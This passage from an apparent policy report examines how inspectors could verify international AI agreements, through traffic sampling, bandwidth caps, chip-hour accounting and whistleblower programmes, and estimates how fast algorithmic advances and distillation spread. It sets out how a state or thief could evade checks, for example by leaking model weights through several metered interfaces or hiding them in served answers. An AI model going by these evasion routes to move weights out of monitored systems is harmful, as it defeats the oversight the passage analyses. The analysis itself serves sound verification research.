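A more serious problem is that the state supplies the sample of answers. If it runs an undeclared model on a tenth of its machines and leaves those answers out, everything the inspectors check will match the declared model. Posing as ordinary customers doesn't help much because, according to Baker and colleagues, it would miss any model not offered to the public, and a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and send them to a compliant model. Inspectors need some way to know what all the machines are doing, including any the state hasn't declared.

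### Watching the cables

One way, which Baker and colleagues describe, is to record a random sample of the traffic between chips with devices attached to the cables. Inspectors then compare the sample with what the declared work should produce. If a state says a group of chips is answering customers' questions but the traffic looks like training, the state has to explain why. The recorded traffic could contain pieces of the weights or of customers' data, so it too would have to go to the trusted cluster.

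The best version of this check is far from ready. To capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign hardware that chipmakers often package with the chips, and the state would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or hand over the key. Devices further from the chips are easier to install but capture less of the traffic.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic about a related idea, a tamper-resistant processor beside each chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. It estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one type in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Grants for research on such devices totaled $4.1 million that year, which is very little for equipment that must resist tampering by a government.

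A simpler check measures only how much data goes in and out. The same report proposes linking, say, 128 chips with fast connections and giving the group only a very slow connection to everything else. Chips that train a model together have to keep sending each other corrections to its weights. For a trillion-weight model at one byte per correction, one full exchange is a terabyte, while an answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. A slow enough connection therefore lets the group serve customers but makes it useless in a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the site but not see any code. According to the report, minor changes to existing technology would be enough.

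This limit could fail if developers learn to train with much smaller or rarer exchanges, which they are trying to do. It also doesn't reveal which model the 128 chips are running, so the group could run an undeclared model for the intelligence services all day without exceeding the limit.

### Six months to move a terabyte

The same approach can slow down theft. Under the six-month test in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the threshold for a one-terabyte model was about half a megabit a second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband line. Any faster interface had to be narrow, such as a service that takes questions and returns answers.

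The limit buys time. On an open 1-gigabit line, the model is gone in a little over two hours, probably before anyone reads the logs. At 63 kilobytes a second, the thief has to keep a steady leak going for half a year without anyone noticing. But the arithmetic is less comforting for other thefts:

| What leaves | How | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model at one byte per weight (1 terabyte) | One interface at 63 kB a second | 6 months |
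| Same model compressed to half a byte per weight | One interface at 63 kB a second | 3 months |
| Compressed model | Four such interfaces at once | About 23 days |
| The whole model | A drive in an employee's pocket | The walk to the car park |

The four-interface leak was possible because the rule tested each interface separately. A treaty could easily fix that by capping the site's total traffic, but the cap would have to exempt the public service, which has to be fast. Ten million customers receiving a total of 10¹¹ tokens a day, at about four bytes per token, take some 4.6 megabytes a second, more than 70 times the speed in the six-month test. A thief who controlled the machines could hide pieces of the weights in the answers. If one per cent of the traffic carried stolen data, a terabyte would get out in about eight months. Measuring the volume of traffic would not reveal this, but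 recomputing a sample of the answers might, because the declared model would not have written the altered ones.

The cap protects the host from thieves, but its larger limitation for a treaty body is that it doesn't protect the other members from the host. The host government can order the operator to copy the weights, or make a copy before anyone installs the meter. The traffic log would show inspectors only that no terabyte had left through the metered cables since a certain date.

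### Chip-hours balance, copies don't

A chemical plant's books have to balance, because matter can't vanish and nobody can copy it. Weights don't obey any such rule, but computing time does, because a chip can't use the same hour twice. Take a data centre with 10,000 H200 chips over 90 days. It has 21.6 million chip-hours to spend:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Declared training, confirmed by partial re-running | 14.0 million |
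| Declared service to customers, confirmed by sampled answers | 6.0 million |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.2 million |
| Unexplained | 0.4 million |

Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the total from outside the chips, for example with meters that record their power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would look for declared work that seems needlessly slow, uses more electricity than it should, or doesn't fit the physical patterns recorded. To keep measurement errors small, they might need a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices worldwide. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

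The unexplained 0.4 million chip-hours are less than 2 per cent of the total. At full speed they would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a seventieth of a 10²⁶-operation training run. That gap could be acceptable under an agreement that limited only large training runs. But an eight-chip server running a trillion-parameter model for the whole 90 days uses only 17,280 chip-hours, so the unexplained time could hide 23 such servers. This is why Baker and colleagues confine most of their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for months.

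*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several data centres with, say, 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors might also have to watch fairly small sites.

### The copy in the safe

None of these checks would detect a hidden copy of a model. If China kept one on a drive in a safe in Chengdu, the fingerprints would still match, the re-run training would reproduce the saved weights, the sampled answers would come from the declared models, and the chip-hours would balance.

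Better instruments wouldn't reveal an undeclared copy of the weights that isn't being used, because verification methods examine only what a state shows or what its machines do. The training record can show that a developer produced a model, but copying the weights leaves no trace in it.

Governments could try to make hidden copies useless instead of finding them. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of encrypting all copies of a model so that only chips with the right security features can decrypt them. A thief or a cheating government could then not use a copy it took. But the developer would have to encrypt the weights from the first day of training, since one earlier unencrypted copy would defeat the scheme. The chips would have to resist tampering by a state that owns them and can take them apart. Inspectors would also still have to establish that no one had hidden a copy of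 the decryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long, short enough to write out by hand.

Inspectors would otherwise have to rely on people who know about the copy. Baker and colleagues doubt this would work well for small uses of a model, since they involve so few people. A government could leave the file with two officials and a technician. If it later used the copy to serve millions of people, it would need thousands of chips and hundreds of staff, and the checks on computing would become useful again.

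### Asking people about research

Research leaves even less evidence than a file, since an idea need not be written down. The treaty body would want to know whether a state is developing methods it has promised to report or to stop, but many experiments are too small to show up in the chip-hour accounts. About half of the innovations in the study that Scher cited needed roughly 10²¹ operations or fewer. One eight-chip server can do that in about 35 hours, using 280 of the 21.6 million chip-hours in the example above.

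Large-scale use of a new method is easier to check. If a developer trains a declared model with a forbidden method, its training code must contain that method. Inspectors who re-run part of the training have the code in the trusted cluster and could search it for methods outside the permitted list. But by then the research is finished, and the developer may already have told others about it.

For the earlier stages, inspectors depend on staff. Baker and colleagues describe a whistleblower programme in which employees can confidentially read parts of their employer's declaration and say whether they are true. All of these employees would meet inspectors regularly in person, so that a government couldn't identify a whistleblower by who had asked for a meeting. The programme could also offer anonymity and money. Inspectors would interview a wider group of staff, using a narrow set of questions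 agreed in advance, such as whether they know of a project missing from the declaration. The narrow questions limit the risk that an employee reveals secrets the treaty doesn't cover. Baker and colleagues considered better lie detectors, but declined to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

The two main reports differ on how well this would work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective" and useful for many kinds of claim. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people are in on the secret and how loyal they are. Much of the difference may come down to the size of the project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each person had an independent 1 per cent chance of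 reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be:

- for the 287 people behind GPT-4, 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94 per cent;
- for a team of five working on a new training method, 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 per cent.

The assumption of independence makes the large project look easier to detect than it is, because a government that picks and watches its staff can make all of them less willing to report at the same time. The small team's 5 per cent is probably too high as well. These programmes therefore look worthwhile for detecting a secret training project but weak for detecting a secret idea. AI systems may also reduce the number of people that large projects need. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They accept that people could remove that behaviour, though someone would then know it had been removed.

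A state could also declare which laboratories and staff work on training methods, much as the Additional Protocol requires for some nuclear research. Inspectors could compare the list with payrolls, published papers and accounts of who used which computers. Baker and colleagues treat a similar check, auditing an organisation's finances, only as a supplement because a state can forge documents. The list would still help inspectors decide whom to interview, and a state would find it hard to explain leaving out a well-known researcher.

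National intelligence agencies would probably supply the best leads. The IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own work. They don't need the suspected state's cooperation, but other treaty members would find their evidence hard to judge, and a government might not want to reveal how it was obtained. Under an AI treaty, Washington might know that a secret project existed but be unable to prove it to anyone else.

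### Duties that can live with a hidden copy

If inspectors can't rule out hidden copies, negotiators should ask of each duty whether it would still be worth having if the other side kept one. Many of them would be:

| Duty | What inspectors could confirm | If the state keeps one hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the models it trains | That declared models match their fingerprints and test results; with more difficulty, that no large training run is missing | Still useful, because the other side knows what the model can do |
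| Secure the weights | That the declared sites meet the agreed security level | Still useful against criminals, though the hidden copy may be badly guarded |
| Do not transfer | That no large file left through the metered cables | Mostly a promise, though a leaked file may be traceable |
| Limit training or large-scale use | That chip-hours roughly balance at known sites | Still useful, because the copy needs many chips to have a large effect |
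| Report research projects | That the declared projects exist | Hardly affected |
| Do not possess | Nothing about copies outside the declared sites | Broken, and nobody can tell |

Lodged fingerprints would help enforce the duty not to transfer weights after a leak has happened. If police in Lagos seize a drive containing weights, they can compare the file's fingerprint with those held by the treaty body and learn which developer's model leaked. If the thief has altered the file, experts might still recognise the model by comparing the weights themselves, which the developer could allow in the trusted cluster. The state responsible would then have to explain how the model leaked.

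Baker and colleagues think that states could begin with whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence, which need little preparation, while engineers develop the technical checks. Until that work makes substantial progress, they expect that a determined state could get round the devices on and around the chips. A first agreement could therefore rely on declarations, fingerprints, site visits and interviews, and add re-running training and monitoring cables later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that physical access can often stand in for missing technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install a camera doesn't need chips with built-in reporting. Governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in some of their most valuable buildings, and the United States and China have not yet agreed to any such inspections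 for AI.

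## How fast algorithmic advances spread without any transfer of weights

If a rival could match a listed model within months by training its own, guarding the weights would delay the rival only by those months. A ban on research achieves little if the ideas spread anyway. The value of both controls therefore depends on how fast the computing needed to reach a given ability falls, and on how new methods reach other developers.

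### Threefold, sixfold or sixtyfold

The estimate of a threefold fall each year comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several colleagues. They studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The estimate therefore leaves out the later training that has since taught models to reason through problems.

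Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took in newer models. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single measure of capability, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra computing, and b is the quality of its methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that one company had trained with the same recipe, so that little except the computing differed. They had enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year:

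e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

A year of better methods had about the same effect as using six times as much computing. But this estimate rests on 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone would give a fourfold fall in the computing needed, and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one. The full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, asked how quickly other developers can match an ability once someone has reached it. For each of about a dozen scores on a general index of AI ability, he tracked the least computing any model had used to reach that score and measured how fast it fell. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the scores he trusted most was about 60-fold. He expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

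The method is sensitive to outliers. The minimum computing needed to reach one score fell at a rate of 30,000-fold a year because xAI's Grok 3 reached it first with a huge amount of computing, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less. Nobody had improved the methods that much in a week. A critic argued that Grok 3 and one other inefficient model drove the whole result, but Scher still got 16-fold and 44-fold after removing both.

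Some of the computing saved in training is spent when the model is used. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed a model the company had released seven and a half months earlier, and took about a tenth as much computing to train. But it wrote so much more text to reach its answers that it cost more to run.

Later estimates have been both higher and lower. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay that reviews all of this work, guesses at a tenfold fall each year and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and separated methods that all developers share from those that belong to one company. Shared methods cut the computing needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency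 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, giving most weight to the computing needed to run a model, and got about 2.5-fold.

| What the estimate tracks | Yearly fall in computing | Range | Months for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 25 |
| Leading models, leaving out distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 |
| Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 7 to 10 |
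| All training, Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 12 |
| Methods that all developers share, 2023–2024 | About 3.5-fold | Not given | 22 |
| Mostly the computing needed to run a model | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 | 30 |

The last column assumes a constant central rate. The rows measure different things, so their average would mean little. *The Closing Window* cites figures from 3 to 60.

### Why followers move faster than leaders

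The first developer to reach an ability doesn't know that its approach will work, and may use far more computing power than necessary. Once it succeeds, other developers know the ability is achievable, and sometimes how the leader achieved it. Progress at the frontier may also take ever more computing power, which followers avoid because they only have to match an existing level.

Followers can also learn from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. In an early demonstration, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the teacher's training computing. A study that counts only the small model's computing therefore records a thirtyfold saving, although the large model had to be trained first.

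Scher includes distilled models because a real follower would use whatever help it could get. Ho and colleagues leave out the ones they know of because they want to measure improvements in methods. For a treaty on guarding weights, Scher's question is more relevant. For a halt, the lower figures are probably a better guide, because if every member stopped at an agreed level, nobody would be ahead for the others to copy.

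### Papers, people and products

Published papers are the easiest channel to trace. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, and it didn't need anyone's weights or secrets to use the other 12. Companies tend to cite their own work, so the true share from outside may be larger.

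Employees who change jobs take with them methods that no paper describes. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most contract terms that stop employees from joining a competitor. Mistral AI, for example, was founded in April 2023 by three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, two of whom had worked on Meta's first Llama model. That September it released a model that, by its own tests, beat a Llama 2 model almost twice the size. Meta had also published papers on Llama, so outsiders can't tell how much the founders relied on unpublished knowledge from their old jobs.

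The number of people who could carry know-how from one company to another is growing quickly. Tadepalli cites an estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022. There seems to be no good public measure of how much know-how moves this way.

A released product can also reveal a method, even if its developer explains nothing. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. The following January, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests. Competitors had learned from o1 that this kind of training was worth the money. Epoch AI finds DeepSeek's speed less mysterious if the computing needed falls severalfold a year, "especially if there was a lot of distillation involved".

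### The distillation allegations of 2026

In January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is also a normal technique, which leading developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) questioned where the line lies between the alleged conduct and standard industry practice.

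On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it significantly shortened development.

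The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million cost of training V3 because it left out the cost of the distilled data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Such omissions can make a follower's low spending look like the result of a better method. Anthropic later said it had found and disrupted further distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports.

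China rejected the charges, which its embassy in Washington called a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Chinese officials said distillation is common across the industry, and the commerce ministry said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

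The totals don't settle how much Chinese models owe to American ones. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector as a whole. Take Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, and assume that each produced 1,000 tokens:

16 million × 1,000 = 16 billion tokens

That is about a thousandth of the 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, too little to replace ordinary training text. The data could still matter a great deal late in training, when a developer uses relatively few good examples to teach a model to reason or write code. The agencies' claim that this made development much faster is plausible, but they have published no comparison with a model trained without the data. American developers also have a commercial interest in the accusation.

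Neither kind of control on weights would have stopped these campaigns. A duty to secure a model protects the file of weights, but the companies allegedly used the service that developers sell to the public. Entry 4E091's 10 per cent rule on training with another model's outputs would not have applied, because the developer in the example would have to train on the 16 billion tokens more than a hundred times to reach 10 per cent.

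Developers can check customers' identities more strictly and, as the agencies suggest, give suspected accounts worse answers. They can also keep their best model in-house so that outsiders cannot distil it.

### What slows the spread

Large experiments are the main obstacle that remains when an idea is public. The evidence on how large they must be is mixed.

Barnett estimated the computing used to develop each innovation on his list. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one eight-chip H200 server could do in about an hour and a half at full speed. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations because they only reorganise the same arithmetic, though some needed many chips to test. Testing one of these, a way of spreading training over many chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Scher cited the finding that about half of the innovations needed little computing.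 Barnett concluded from it that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and he drew the same conclusion about US chip controls on rival states.

His method favours that conclusion in some ways. He counted only what successful papers reported, which leaves out failed experiments and later full-scale tests, and he looked only at open models and pre-training. Even so, the number of operations researchers used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation that needs real training runs will take about 10²⁴ operations by 2028, and caps that now look harmless to research would start to hurt it.

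A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate, and could not simply be scaled up from small versions. This is compatible with Barnett's finding, because Barnett gave every innovation equal weight, counting a small trick as much as the transformer, while the Chicago team looked at the advances that mattered most. The team's finding bears more directly on a halt, because a few large advances could account for most of the danger.

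Some ideas also yield large gains only when a developer has many chips. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer with an older type of network. For the same result, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computing at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The researchers extrapolated to 10²³ operations, far beyond their largest test at about 10¹⁸, and estimated a saving of more than 20,000 times. In their analysis, most of the gain came from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both ideas have been public for years. If this analysis is right, a ban on new research would do less than its supporters hope, because old ideas would keep yielding gains as developers bought more chips. A limit on chips would do more, because it would hold back those gains as well.

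Mertens and colleagues similarly attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to computing, which grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied. Better methods mattered far more for less capable models. Among major developers, the computing needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold. A follower with few chips can therefore rebuild older abilities, but it will struggle to keep up with the leaders.

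Secrecy has also grown. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing, and Alibaba has now withheld the weights of a flagship model. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers got up to 61 times more from the same computing than small developers did, so companies apparently keep some advantages despite published papers and departing staff. However, the 61-fold figure is for Microsoft, whose Phi models were trained heavily on text written by larger models, so some of its apparent advantage may come from distillation rather than secret methods.

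### How much delay each control might buy

Suppose a follower starts with methods as good as the leader's but a tenth of the computing. To match the leader's current results, it must wait until the computing needed has fallen tenfold. By these estimates, that takes roughly 25 months if the amount falls threefold a year and 7 months if it falls sixtyfold.

| Control | Delay | What the range assumes |
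|---|---|---|
| Guard the weights of a closed model | 4 to 8 months | Someone publishes an equally good model after the recent lag |
| The same, if nobody publishes one | 7 to 25 months | The follower has a tenth of the leader's computing |
| Also block distillation | 0 to 9 months more | Distillation explains between none and all of the gap between a sixfold and a sixtyfold fall |
| Also end publication of training research | 7 to 25 months more | Progress slows by half, and staff take nothing with them |
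| Hold a rival to a hundredth of the leader's computing | 13 to 50 months | Chip controls work, and the rival keeps finding better methods |

The lower end for distillation is zero because Ho and colleagues got similar results in a separate check that included distilled models. The row on publication uses Mertens and colleagues' finding that shared and private methods contributed about equally to making small models efficient. Stopping the shared half would slow the fall from threefold a year to about 1.7-fold, and the delay would double. This overstates the control's effect, since people would still change jobs and take methods with them.

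The figures cover only training a new model, so they don't apply to anyone who obtains the weights by theft or from an open release. Listing closed weights would therefore, on its own, probably delay others by less than a year at best, unless the companies that now publish strong models stop doing so.

Measuring how much the computing needed for a fixed ability falls each year, among the most capable models, would narrow these ranges. Tadepalli reaches a similar view in studying whether AI systems could speed up their own development without more chips. In his simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer, compared with 24 per cent for knowing everything else.

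Researchers would have to measure the rate separately for models that learned from a stronger model's outputs and models that did not, because a treaty can restrict access to a model but can't undo a published idea. Such data could also test a forecast by Scher. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, scored 65.9 on his index in September 2025. He expected someone to reach 65 within a year using about 1.9 × 10²³ operations, a twentyfold fall, while his critic expected about 3 × 10²³. Outsiders can only estimate the operations used to train most models, and the error can easily exceed the difference between those two forecasts. A treaty that made members declare training operations and test results for every listed model would supply the data needed to check them.
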